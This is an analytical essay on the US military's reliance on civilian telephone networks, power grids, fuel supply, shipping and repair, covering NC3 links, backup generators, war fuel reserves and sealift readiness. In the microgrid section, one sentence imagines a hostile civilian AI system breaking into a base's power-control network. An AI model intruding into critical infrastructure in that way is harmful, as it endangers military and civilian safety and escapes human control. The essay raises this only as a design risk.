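According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, the Air Force worried during the Cold War about a nuclear attack on the Bell telephone system and the power grid. Many of its war games opened with nuclear strikes on Washington and high-altitude explosions over Nebraska. Planners feared that such attacks would lead to a "ragged" American response, which would do less damage than a coordinated one.

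Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) still depends on civilian infrastructure. The Department of Defense lists ordinary telephone lines, undersea cables and commercial satellites among the means it uses. The Department does not say which layer of NC3 each belongs to, but presumably most are part of the everyday network.

The thin line's wired network is the most likely point of contact with civilian infrastructure. Guerrero compares it to a commercial long-distance provider's service and writes that commercial and military wired networks are "indistinguishable" from it. This does not show that launch orders travel over leased commercial lines. But the Pentagon leases part of its main long-distance network, so some cables in the thin line may not be under military control from end to end.

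The radio links depend less on civilian networks, because a military transmitter can reach a military receiver by VLF radio or AEHF satellite without using a telephone company's equipment. If civilian networks failed without a nuclear war, these links would work better than in the attack they were built for, since nuclear explosions would not have disturbed the atmosphere and the satellites would probably be intact. The order would very likely get through in the first days. After that, it would depend on whether the ground stations, air bases and control centres still had power and staff.

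### The 2010 outage in Wyoming

The most instructive public failure happened without an attack. On 23 October 2010, a control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. This was a third of the base's missiles and a ninth of the American land-based force, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* reported. (Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, a Defense Department news story, gives the base 450 missiles, which was the national total.)

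The Air Force soon blamed its own equipment, correcting early press reports of a power failure that Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) had relayed. Cronk quotes a spokesman who said that a launch control center apparently "didn't wait to take its turn". This suggests that several centers take turns transmitting on a shared channel, and that one can disrupt the rest by transmitting at the wrong moment. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reports that the same spokesman traced the problem to a faulty circuit board.

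The crews received error messages and warnings that the launch facilities were "down". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) described how troops hurried to the silos to check that nobody had broken in. They found no damage or signs of sabotage. The Air Force insisted that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. That is plausible, since an E-6B crew can launch them without the control centres, but the public could not check this.

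Pessin reports that the type of part behind the outage had also broken down at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. The Air Force therefore had about a decade to find out that one board could disrupt a group of missiles. Either it did not draw that conclusion or it did not fix the problem everywhere.

The outage was also a small common-cause failure. Some invented numbers show why this matters for the thin line. Suppose each of four routes has a 30% chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Now add a 5% chance of a fault that stops all four together. The total becomes

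0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 5.8%,

about seven times as high. Adding a fifth route would barely help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

### Doubts about survival

Cortino and Murphy write that experts frequently question whether links built to survive an attack would do so. They cite as an example James Acton's 2024 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, "The Survivability of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities". Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, had argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten command systems that are in space or far from the fighting and serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

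The AEHF satellites carry communications for both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy might attack one only to disrupt conventional communications but, as Harvey points out, would weaken nuclear communications as well. The US government could then have trouble telling whether the attack was part of a conventional war or the start of a nuclear one.

Technology may also be making other parts of NC3 easier to hit. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* points to changes over the past few decades, including large gains in weapon accuracy, that have made command systems easier to find and destroy. This threat applies mainly to fixed sites, and less to aircraft in flight or submarines that only need to receive messages.

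One proposal is to spread nuclear command across many more satellites. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400. This helps against weapons that destroy satellites one at a time, but it would do little against a software fault common to all 400.

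Nobody outside government can reliably estimate the chance that an order arrives, and official estimates may be too optimistic. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction released under freedom of information law. He argues that its methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations under nuclear attack.

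The Pentagon's published planning arithmetic, which is not the method Hayes criticises, shows how easily communications can drop out of such estimates. It gives the chance that a weapon reaches its target area as

probability of arrival = weapon reliability × survival before launch × chance of penetrating defences.

If each factor is 0.9, the formula gives 0.73. It has no separate term for the chance that the crew receives the order. If that chance were only 80%, the true figure would be 0.58. Planners may well allow for this elsewhere, but reading 0.73 as the strength of the deterrent assumes perfect communications.

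None of this shows that the thin line would fail. An attacker would have to block every route to every force, including submarines whose positions are unknown, and could not be sure it had succeeded. Deterrence probably survives considerable doubt about whether the line would work. Keeping detailed control of a long nuclear war is much more demanding, so the doubts matter more there.

### Replacing the old equipment

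The Congressional Budget Office expects nuclear command, control and communications to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of the present system dates from the Cold War, and the command aircraft are among the parts that most urgently need replacing. In 2020 the Pentagon planned to replace the E-4B and E-6B under one programme, but it has since split the work into three programmes.

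The Navy's part is the E-130J Phoenix II, a version of the C-130J-30 transport plane that will carry out only the TACAMO relay mission. The Navy bought three airframes in September 2024. It has now accepted the first from Lockheed Martin, according to Coughlan in *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications*. Contractors still have to install the communications equipment that would turn this new but ordinary transport plane into an E-130J.

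The programme has had trouble with that installation. In July 2026, the Canadian military news site 45eNord.ca reported that GAO, in its latest annual review of weapons programmes, found that the decision to begin low-rate production had slipped by about a year, to April 2029. Contractors have to cut the weight of existing equipment so that the smaller aircraft can carry it. The Navy's programme office told GAO that the work remained on track but supplied no supporting documents, and GAO's own analysis suggested otherwise.

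Cortino and Murphy expected the new aircraft to replace the E-6B in the late 2020s. A production decision in April 2029 makes this very unlikely. The Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038, so the delay need not leave a gap, but the Navy will have to rely for longer on 16 old aircraft that are becoming harder to maintain.

The new design, based on the C-130J-30, is slower than a 707 and cannot fly as high. Flying lower shortens the range of line-of-sight radio because the horizon is closer. For an aircraft at 10 kilometres, the horizon is about 360 kilometres away. But the C-130J can use many more airfields, including rough ones, and is still in production. These qualities may matter more to a force that has lost its main bases and usual suppliers.

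The E-130J will not launch land-based missiles or act as a backup headquarters for Strategic Command, so those tasks will require another aircraft. The Air Force began approaching industry about a "Looking Glass-Next" programme in December 2025. Congress then restricted some Air Force funds until the service submitted an acquisition plan.

The E-4C, which will replace the E-4B, is further along. The Pentagon gave the contract to Sierra Nevada Corporation in April 2024 and requested $1.8 billion for the programme in its 2026 budget. Cortino and Murphy expect it to enter service in the mid to late 2030s, when the oldest E-4Bs will be about 60 years old. The Space Force is also developing successors to the AEHF satellites. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service primer gave 2032 as the target for their first operational use.

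### The move to internet-like networks

Replacing the aircraft and satellites mostly preserves the thin line, but changing its networks may alter it more. Older NC3 equipment had little exposure to cyberattack because it was isolated from the internet, and many of its links joined one fixed point to another. The Pentagon now requires new systems to work on internet-like networks.

Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, described this as a shift from hard-wired links to a network based on Internet Protocol, the addressing system that lets computers exchange data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command and Control Critical to Strategic Deterrence* reported that he hoped the change would give presidents more time and room to decide. Such a network can also send data around a damaged junction and could carry the voice and video that Harvey thinks a president would need.

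The Department of Defense expects cyber risks to "accelerate" as systems move to internet protocols, and it leaves designers to build in the defences. Cortino and Murphy add that some of these networks and digital services may not have been tested in all the conditions they would face after an attack. Congress has responded by requiring a yearly assessment of NC3's resistance to cyberattack and a defence plan based on specific threats.

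A network can use internet protocols without being connected to the internet, so adopting them does not automatically put launch orders within reach of a hostile civilian system. It does make military equipment more like commercial equipment. If the new satellites, aircraft and command centres run the same networking software, a single flaw could affect several routes at once, which was much less likely when each route had its own wiring and machines.

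## Electric power when the grid is down

Every link in the thin line needs electricity at both ends, and in normal times civilian utilities supply much of it. Even the missile fields bought power from them. Fladhammer (2026), in *Powering the front line of the Cold War*, recounts that rural electric co-operatives supplied 144 Minuteman sites in North Dakota. When the grid fails, such a site has to run on batteries until its generators start, shed nonessential loads and keep its fuel tanks filled.

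### From grid failure to generator

The University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016) describes an underground Minuteman launch centre as it was laid out in about 1968. The Air Force has since changed parts of that layout. An automatic switch monitors the utility's power. If the power is bad, the switch disconnects it and starts a diesel generator in an underground room near the crew's capsule.

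The crew's essential equipment keeps running while the diesel starts. The equipment draws power from small generators on a rotating shaft. A motor powered by the grid or the diesel normally turns the shaft, and if that power fails, a battery-driven motor immediately takes over. The batteries weigh about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms) each.

Fuel flows to the diesel by gravity from a 100-gallon tank. A float switch is supposed to start a pump that refills this tank from a much larger one buried outside, but the switch was unreliable and the pump tended to leak. Staff therefore checked the fuel level by eye every day and could refill the tank with a hand crank if necessary.

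A nearby nuclear explosion would slam shut the valves in the air ducts, and the diesel generator would then stop, because otherwise it would use up the oxygen and fill the building with exhaust. The crew would have only batteries until someone reopened the valves. The Air Force classifies how long the batteries last, but they only need to last long enough to launch the missiles. In a civilian collapse without a nuclear attack, the valves would stay open and the generator could keep running. The supervisor of a preserved launch centre told Fladhammer that these sites stored enough fuel for up to six weeks.

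The missile silos have separate backup power. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, emergency generators support all 150 silos (Brosam, *Power production maintains alert operations*). Batteries are the "tertiary power source", after the grid and the generators, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Power up* (2019). Malmstrom's silos are spread over 13,800 square miles, so refuelling and repairing the generators requires vehicles, drivers and passable roads.

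A large command bunker has many more loads to manage. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which houses missile-warning staff, normally uses city power and has six 1,750-kilowatt diesel generators, according to the Military Communications and Electronics Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*. *October is Air Force Energy Action Month* (Simpson, 2017) describes how technicians disconnect the bunker from a failing grid, shed noncritical loads and move the rest to diesel.

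The bunker stores its fuel in a cave, so using less electricity makes the fuel last longer. Simpson reports that the site used almost 20% less electricity in 2016 than in 2003, and equates this to having a 20% larger cave. The gain is closer to 25%, since 1/0.8 = 1.25, but only if critical loads fell by the same percentage as total use.

### Fuel and the 14-day target

A well-loaded diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. A site with a steady critical load of one megawatt therefore needs

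1,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.07 = 1,680 gallons a day,

or 23,520 gallons (about 89,000 litres) for 14 days. Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, a study funded partly by the Defense Department, modelled a very large base with an average critical load of 11.2 megawatts. By the same arithmetic, that base would need about 263,000 gallons.

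Marqusee and his co-authors write that a base typically stores enough diesel to run its generators for two to seven days. Some generators on Malmstrom's main base can run for up to 174 hours on full tanks, according to Brosam's *Power production turns the lights up*. That is about seven days, near the top of the range. A typical base would therefore need fuel deliveries well before the end of a 14-day outage.

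The 14-day target comes from an Army directive of February 2017. Before then, according to the U.S. Army, the general assumption was that a base had to withstand an outage of two or three days. An Army official cited in *Army pursuing 14-day energy, water independence for installations* (Vergun, 2017) explained that planners had studied past power and water outages and matched them to the needs of critical missions. According to the Department of Defense's *Metrics and Standards for Energy Resilience at Military Installations* (2021), the Pentagon later made 14 days the minimum for all the services unless they set their own figure. Two weeks is long compared with the three days of fuel that CISA (2023) gives as typical for its lowest level of civilian resilience, but planners based it on past outages rather than on a collapse lasting months.

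The same Pentagon policy also requires missile fields and early-warning radars that perform critical missions to have power 99.9999% of the time, which allows about one second of outage every 14 days. Diesel generators take longer than a second to start, so these sites depend on batteries even if every generator works.

### How often generators fail

Engineers describe a generator's reliability by its *mean time to failure*, the average number of hours it runs before it breaks down. Marqusee and colleagues put this at 1,662 hours for well-maintained emergency generators of the sizes that bases use. If the risk of failure stays constant from hour to hour, the chance that a generator is still running after t hours is

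R(t) = e^(−t/MTTF),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure. Fourteen days is 336 hours, so one generator has about an 82% chance of lasting that long. With two independent generators, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.18², or about 97%.

The estimate comes from maintenance records for 239 generators, collected for a doctoral thesis that the US Navy supported. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 1,180 to 2,410 hours, which puts a single generator's chance of lasting 14 days between 75% and 87%. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* (Marqusee and Jenket, 2020) describes its two main data sets as non-public, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

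Other generators were less reliable. A study of 147 poorly maintained ones in Hong Kong found a mean time to failure of 61 hours, which implies a chance of less than 1% of running for two weeks without failing. Emergency generators at American nuclear power plants had a mean time to failure of 636 hours, which implies a 59% chance. They are mostly larger than the generators on military bases, and Marqusee and colleagues could not tell whether size or maintenance explained the difference. Since nuclear plants presumably maintain their generators well, a mean time to failure of 1,662 hours may be too optimistic for some military sites.

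The simple formula also leaves out failure to start. Marqusee and colleagues estimate that a well-maintained generator fails to start in only 0.13% of attempts. They had to guess the number of attempts for most of the generators, but even ten times that rate would barely change the 14-day result.

Failures with a shared cause matter more than independent ones, as they do for the thin line's routes. If two generators shared a tank and bad fuel had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of stopping both, the chance of losing both within 14 days would rise from about 3% to 8%. Marqusee and colleagues also leave out floods and fuel shortages, both of which could stop many generators at once.

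They also assume that nobody repairs a generator during the outage. Repairs normally take an average of 37 hours, including the wait for parts and technicians. If crews could maintain that pace, a single generator would be available about 98% of the time, however long the outage lasted. Without repairs, it has only a 55% chance of running continuously for six weeks, which is how long a launch centre's fuel could last. Over three months that chance falls to 27%, and the chance that at least one of two generators is still running is 47%. So in a collapse lasting months, mechanics and spare parts could matter as much as the amount of stored fuel.

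### Tests that cut the power

The armed forces test this with *black start* exercises, in which they cut a base off from the grid and see whether its critical missions continue. Pentagon policy limits each exercise to five days and requires every service to test at least five bases a year. Hoodline's *U.S. Military Bases Conduct Blackout Drills to Bolster Energy Resilience* (2025) reported that this requirement now runs through 2032.

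Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, runs power-outage exercises at US bases that last up to 15 hours, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. Hoodline, summarising the laboratory's experience, reported that every exercise had uncovered problems. Some bases relied on unstable backup power, and at others communications failed because the batteries were old or inadequate. A base with working generators can therefore still lose the communications its mission needs.

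Results from individual bases are mostly reassuring, but the tests were short. Hill Air Force Base in Utah went without grid power for ten hours, and its energy manager reported no major infrastructure problems, though some things needed improvement (Chism, 2024, *Hill AFB tests power outage readiness*). At Fort Stewart in Georgia, generators were running within a minute of the cut in April 2026, but a crew had to work on getting one back online (U.S. Army, 2026, *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*). A week earlier, an eight-hour test at Camp Humphreys, an American base in South Korea, cut power only to selected facilities, and some staff had to move elsewhere to continue their work (Nagan, 2026, *No power, no problem*).

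Tests can also take place under easier conditions than a real emergency. Fort McCoy in Wisconsin held its test when little training was under way, which probably made it easier, according to DVIDS's *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise to test energy resiliency*. Where disconnecting from the grid is not feasible, staff may talk through a scenario instead.

A well-maintained generator has a better than 99% chance of starting and running for eight hours, so a test of that length is little evidence of how it would perform on the tenth day of an outage, but it can expose poor maintenance. The U.S. Army's *Black Start tests Fort Carson resiliency* describes a test of backup power for 93 critical facilities in Colorado. If each facility had one generator, the failure rates above imply less than one expected failure in eight hours with good maintenance, and about 13 with maintenance as poor as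 in the Hong Kong study. The number of generators that fail is therefore a better guide to a base's endurance than whether the exercise went well overall.

Findings from black start exercises led directly to several funded projects at Fort Hood in Texas, according to the U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*.

### Microgrids and small reactors

Most bases attach one generator to each critical building, or two where the work is especially important. A *microgrid* instead connects a few larger generators to all the critical buildings and can run separately from the civilian grid. The armed forces are also paying for small nuclear reactors that could supply a base for years.

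| Supply | Endurance | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One generator per building | Typically two to seven days on stored fuel | Diesel and spare parts |
| Diesel microgrid | The same fuel limit, but individual breakdowns matter much less | Diesel, spare parts and support for its control software |
| Small reactor | Years by design, not yet shown on a base | Specialist staff, parts and eventually new nuclear fuel |

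Generators that each serve a single building work poorly on a large base because a mission often needs several buildings at once. Marqusee and colleagues modelled a very large base with 160 critical buildings, 40 of them top priority. With two generators in each of the 40, any one building has about a 97% chance of having power throughout a 14-day outage. The chance that all 40 do is the unrounded value of that probability to the 40th power, or about 25%.

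On the same base, a microgrid with 11 generators would have a 91% to 98% chance of carrying the entire critical load for 14 days. If several generators failed, operators could cut power to less important buildings, with a close to 100% chance of keeping the top-priority ones supplied. These figures apply only if fuel keeps arriving and the base's own wiring keeps working. The wiring is a large assumption on bases where it already causes most outages.

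A microgrid needs a communications network to control it, and that network may have outside links if the base trades electricity with the civilian grid. A hostile civilian AI system might be able to break in through this network. A generator attached to one building needs no network and so avoids this risk, but microgrids are the better choice if civilian power simply fails.

Reactors would largely remove the need for fuel deliveries. Project Pele, a Defense Department prototype that fits into four shipping containers, should produce 1.5 megawatts, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Diesel generators would burn about 920,000 gallons a year to supply the same power. *Project Pele progress* (Nuclear News, 2025) reported that a full core of nuclear fuel reached Idaho in late 2025, while the manufacturer, BWXT, was still assembling the reactor in Virginia. Power Magazine reported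 plans to move the reactor to Idaho in 2026 and begin testing as early as 2027. Nuclear Engineering International expected it to start producing electricity in 2028.

The Army's Janus programme is meant to put commercial reactors on working bases. On 26 August 2026, the Army paired five companies with Forts Bragg, Campbell, Hood, Benning and Drum. It wants at least one reactor operating by 30 September 2028, according to MeriTalk. World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* reports that the companies could receive up to $2.2 billion between 2027 and 2031, but only if they meet technical milestones. All five sites are Army posts, so the first reactors would do little for nuclear command. The Air Force has a separate programme that aims for a demonstration by 2030, according to Nuclear News' *Air Force selects three microreactor developers for ANPI* (2026).

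Reactor technology moved quickly in 2026. Four new American test reactors achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction that summer, three of them at Idaho National Laboratory. Achieving a chain reaction is still far from supplying a base with power through a winter. A senior Army official quoted in Air University's *Army selects vendors, sites for nuclear microreactors* said the Army wanted reactors that could deliver power for years, not just for a brief demonstration.

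A base with a reactor would still need batteries and diesel for when the reactor shut down, and people who could run and repair the reactor. Under Janus, the companies that build the reactors will also operate them (Sinico, 2026, *US Army to spend $2 billion nuclear microreactors for bases*). Unless the Army trains its own crews, the electricity will depend on civilian staff continuing to come to work.

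## Fuel reserves, transport and repair in military hands

A site with a critical load of one megawatt burns about 23,500 gallons of generator diesel in two weeks. A B-52 bomber with full tanks holds nearly twice that. Mobile forces need much more fuel than buildings do, and they also need ships, spare parts and mechanics. *Organic logistics* is the supply, transport and repair work that the military does with its own equipment and staff.

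### How the United States sizes its fuel reserve

A *war reserve* is stock set aside for wartime use and not for daily consumption. The American rules for fuel are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Management Policy for Energy Commodities and Related Services* (2015). Each service works out from the regional commanders' war plans how much fuel it would burn per day at each location. The Joint Staff checks the totals, and every two years an assistant secretary of defense approves the number of days of supply that each region should hold. In simplified form,

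required reserve = planned daily wartime demand × days until resupply arrives.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel for all the services, keeps the reserve in depots at or near where forces would use it.

The reserve is meant to last through the early stages of a war "until stocks can be replenished", so a depot holding only the required amount will run out at the end of that period if resupply never comes. The same rules require officials to use commercial and foreign suppliers as much as possible in both war and peace, to hold no more stock than they need, and to avoid owning fuel facilities where companies can provide them. This saves money in normal times but reduces how long the military could operate after a civilian collapse.

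The requirement may have changed since 2015. Reed told the Senate that Transportation Command, which now manages bulk fuel delivery worldwide, had produced a "revamped" calculation in fiscal year 2025. The calculation followed studies of two regional commands and a study of allied forces, which he said had revealed gaps between demand and capacity that planners could not see before. He did not publish the new totals.

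### Where the fuel chain is civilian

The US military buys finished fuel from commercial refineries rather than refining its own, and much of it then travels through commercial pipelines or on commercial vessels. Bloomberg Law's *Vane Line to Proceed With $203 Million Fuel Transport Contract* describes a contract under which a private company's tugs and barges carry military jet fuel and marine diesel between ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts.

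Military staff do more of the work towards the end of the supply chain. Under the 2015 rules, the Navy brings fuel ashore as far as the high-water mark, the Army distributes it inland, and the Air Force flies it to remote places that need it at once. The Navy's supply ships refuel warships at sea, but must themselves be refilled. Reed reported that the number of vessels equipped to transfer bulk fuel to these supply ships at sea had risen from 3 to 15, and that the American-flagged tanker fleet had grown from 50 to 63.

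The Strategic Petroleum Reserve would help the military less than its size suggests, because it holds crude oil, which aircraft and tanks cannot burn. According to GAO, the government planned to release 172 million barrels from the reserve in response to the 2026 Iran war, which is more than twice what the Pentagon buys in a year. Before the military could use that oil, civilian workers would have to pump it from salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana to a refinery, process it and ship the fuel, and every step needs electricity.

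The armed forces would probably get priority for whatever fuel was left in the country, however. The Pentagon buys about 80 million barrels a year, or 219,000 a day, which is roughly 1% of American oil consumption. Its rules also call for fuel systems that can use available commercial fuels. If the grid failed, soldiers could in principle drain civilian storage tanks with portable pumps and carry on for months at a peacetime rate. Difficulties in finding the fuel, moving it and checking its quality would limit them before the supply ran short. A force in the western Pacific could not rely on civilian stocks in the United States.

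Britain sold its military pipeline and storage network to a Spanish company in 2015 and now buys the service from it. Russia has kept dedicated pipeline and railway troops, who can lay temporary fuel lines and repair track. These troops make the Russian army less dependent on civilian labour close to its own borders, but most Russian rail freight is hauled by electric locomotives, which need a working grid.

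### Days of supply

The standard measure of fuel endurance is

days of supply = usable stock ÷ daily wartime burn.

Here is an illustrative calculation with assumed inputs. Take a full depot with a capacity of 250 million gallons, the figure that UPI (2022) gave for Red Hill in Hawaii. At 42 gallons to the barrel, that is 5.95 million barrels. Suppose that all of it is jet fuel and that 90% is usable, since pumps cannot reach the last of the fuel in a tank. For the burn, use the 900,000 barrels a day of jet fuel that the Heritage Foundation's *Sustaining 900,000 bpd JP-8 Fuel Delivery in a Taiwan Conflict* assumes for a war over Taiwan. Then

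5.36 million barrels ÷ 900,000 barrels a day ≈ 6 days.

At the Pentagon's average worldwide peacetime rate of use, the same stock would last about 24 days. How long it lasts depends mostly on the assumed rate, and 900,000 barrels a day is very high, more than four times all the fuel the Pentagon normally buys. That figure comes from a think tank arguing that the United States is weak in the Pacific, so it is better read as an upper estimate than as a forecast.

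Delivery can limit the fuel supply more than stock does. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Fuel System* (2026) estimates that the Navy's supply ships can deliver only 265,000 to 280,000 barrels a day. If those ships had to carry all the depot's fuel, emptying the depot would take about 19 days. The forces would receive less than a third of the fuel they needed each day, and aircraft would stop flying before the depot ran out.

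### Red Hill and dispersed storage

Red Hill was a nearly ideal enclave for fuel. The Navy built it inside a ridge above Pearl Harbor during the Second World War, and fuel could flow downhill to the harbour without pumps. GAO (2024) called it a significant reserve for American ships and aircraft in the region.

In November 2021, fuel from the Navy's Red Hill depot contaminated the drinking water at Pearl Harbor. Hawaii's health department ordered the Navy to stop operations and empty the 18 working tanks (EPA, *Closure of the Red Hill Bulk Fuel Storage Facility*). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin decided in March 2022 to close the depot permanently. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the remaining fuel would go to other sites around the Indo-Pacific once draining began that October. The Navy was still publishing updates on the decommissioning in April 2026 (Navy Closure Task Force-Red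 Hill, *Red Hill Highlights*, 2026).

Austin's argument for the change was partly military. In a statement carried by Seapower's *SECDEF Orders Closure of Navy's Red Hill Bulk Fuel Storage Facility*, he said that one huge depot had probably made sense in 1943 but made much less sense now that forces were spread out and threats more sophisticated. The Pentagon would move faster to many smaller stocks, on land and at sea. One of the new sites is in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, where construction of a fuel facility formally began in September 2025 (Knodell, 2025, *Military looks to Papua New Guinea for alternative to Red Hill facility*).

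Dispersing fuel makes sense against China, which would need more missiles to destroy ten depots than one. It is less clearly an improvement if civilian supply is lost. Small tanks need more frequent deliveries, fuel kept in tankers needs crews, and a depot in another country needs that country's cooperation and its port. When full, Red Hill could fuel the ships already at Pearl Harbor without any of these.

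Audits of the remaining depots have had mixed results. In April 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Defense Logistics Agency did not consistently provide the required oversight of its fuel depots, and that officials had not properly overseen repair and modernisation projects at the five depots the auditors visited. The inspector general's 2025 *Audit of U.S. Air Force Government-Owned, Government‑Operated Aviation Bulk Fuel Facilities* concluded that four Air Force depots in South Korea generally held as much jet fuel as they were supposed to. The inspector general has also examined whether forces in the Pacific could pump fuel from ship to beach without a port, but the findings are classified.

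Record-keeping is also a problem. In 2023 GAO reported that auditors had found a serious weakness in the Defense Logistics Agency's accounts, because the agency could not document how much of its fuel was in pipelines or in transit. The agency also needed agreements with about 500 installations on who was responsible for the fuel they stored, and by October 2022 it had made 10. This matters for the days-of-supply formula because fuel in a commercial pipeline may belong to the military, but no base can use it once the pumps stop.

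The Navy has since moved control of its bulk fuel operations to the command that runs its bases. *Red Hill Lessons Learned* (San Nicolas-Perez, 2026) presents the change as a way to make one authority responsible.

### The fuel shock of 2026

The Iran war partly tested how the armed forces cope with a disrupted fuel market. In April 2026, with oil and gas flows through the Strait of Hormuz badly disrupted, the head of the International Energy Agency warned that Europe might have about six weeks of jet fuel left (The Daily Beast, *Trump War Chaos Sparks Alarming Jet Fuel Shortage Warning*). He added that recovery could take up to two years even after a ceasefire, because the war had damaged more than 80 energy facilities.

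The main effect on the Pentagon was higher fuel prices. ABC News' *Higher gas prices fueling pain at the Pentagon* reported that the average cost of a barrel rose from $154.14 in October to $195.72 in April, which could add more than $1 billion to the year's costs. The Army, already $4 billion to $6 billion short, partly for other reasons, cancelled dozens of training courses and held many helicopter crews to minimum flying hours. According to an internal assessment of III Armored Corps, a formation of about 70,000 soldiers, restoring affected units to their pre-war training levels could take more than a year.

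The forces fighting the war evidently had fuel, and units at home absorbed the shortage of money. That is a reasonable way to ration, but the episode provides little evidence of what would happen if refineries and pipelines stopped, because the market was still working and the Pentagon could outbid other buyers. It does show that a fuel problem can do lasting harm to readiness even when fuel is available.

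### Ships, aircraft and railways

Aircraft can carry soldiers overseas quickly, but most of an army's equipment has to go by sea. Reed puts the requirement for large military transport aircraft, the C-5 and C-17, at 275. A C-17 can carry one main battle tank, and an American armoured brigade has 87 tanks and several hundred other vehicles. In an emergency the Pentagon can also call on 253 commercial aircraft from airlines that have signed up in advance, which can carry troops and boxed cargo but not tanks.

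The US government's own cargo ships can probably carry most of an army overseas, since commercial ships under the main sealift agreement provide only about a fifth of the capacity for that move. But the same commercial ships provide nearly all the capacity for supplying the army once it is there. If merchant shipping companies stopped working, the United States might still be able to deliver an army across an ocean, but it could hardly feed and rearm it there.

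Even the initial deployment depends partly on civilians. The Army owns the heavy-duty railcars that take tanks to port, but private railways own the locomotives and most of the track. All of those railcars must be retired by 2035. The civilian mariners who crew the government's ships have become scarcer as the American merchant fleet has shrunk.

### The 2019 Turbo Activation exercise

Most of the government's cargo ships are normally moored with small maintenance crews. To test whether they would work in a crisis, Transportation Command orders *turbo activations*, in which ships must take on a full crew and put to sea at short notice. The largest took place in September 2019.

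*America's Surge Sealift* (Mercogliano, 2020) lists the fleet at that time as 15 ships under the Navy's Military Sealift Command and 46 under the Maritime Administration. *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (Defense News, 2019) reports that Transportation Command called up 33 of these 61 ships at once. All but one left port, but many had faults that would have limited or delayed them, and the command concluded that less than half of the fleet would be fully prepared to get under way for a major operation. *Turbo Activation* (gCaptain) gives the overall success rate as 40.7%, against a readiness goal of 85%. At that rate, about 25 of the 61 ships would be fully ready.

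Of the 33 ships, 32 could sail, but about two in five were ready on the stricter measure. Which figure matters depends on the task. A ship with a faulty ramp or a weak boiler may be good enough to move supplies slowly between friendly ports, but perhaps not to deliver a brigade on time.

The 2019 exercise may also have made the fleet look more ready than it was. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* points out that some ships have been through several activations and others through few or none, so the condition of many is unknown. It also found that there may be enough mariners for the first crews, but that those crews could wait a long time for relief. An activation of a few days does not test whether relief crews can be found. The exercise also left in place the ports, tugs, repair yards and telephones the crews relied on.

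The 40.7% figure is out of date because the fleet has since changed, and no later exercise has produced a newer public figure. Reed told the Senate that 14 ships retired in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, including all eight Fast Sealift Ships. Ships that formerly stored Army equipment abroad have replaced nearly two million square feet of the lost cargo space, and the government has bought seven used vessels. Another 11 ships are due to retire between 2027 and 2031.

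The U.S. Army's *America's Achilles' Heel* describes a later test of ship loading, Operation Turbo Fusion, in which soldiers moved thousands of vehicles and containers through four seaports over more than 75 days. It judges the operation a tactical success but warns that the friction exposed there would become "catastrophic fractures" in a large war. Army planning assumes that such a war would require loading about 50 ships, roughly double the number that the 2019 rate would yield.

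### Depots, arsenals and what they buy in

American law bars each service from spending more than half of its depot maintenance money on contractors, and it requires the Pentagon to keep a core repair capability that government employees run with government equipment. As a result, the military can do more of its own heavy repair than its dependence on commercial transport might suggest.

The Army's depot at Anniston in Alabama rebuilds tanks, and the one at Corpus Christi in Texas overhauls helicopters. Air Force staff in Oklahoma overhaul bombers and tanker aircraft, and those at Hill Air Force Base in Utah support the Minuteman missiles. Four government shipyards maintain nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Arsenals make a small range of new equipment, such as gun barrels at Watervliet in New York.

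The military's own factories still depend largely on outside suppliers. Watervliet has to buy its steel. The government owns several of the plants that make explosives, propellant and shells, but companies run them. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and came to rely on imports, notably from Poland. The Army did not order a new domestic plant until 2024. The services also don't always know where a part comes from. In 2022 the Pentagon briefly stopped accepting new F-35 fighters after it discovered that a magnet in each one contained an alloy made in China.

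Depots can keep going for a while without new parts if mechanics strip some vehicles to repair others. Suppose a hypothetical brigade has 80 working tanks, 2% break down each day, and mechanics can repair half of the broken ones with parts from the rest. The brigade then loses about 1% of its tanks a day, leaving around 59 after a month. Without repair it would have about 44. Stripping vehicles for parts works best with old, simple and numerous equipment, and worst with a small fleet of complicated aircraft.

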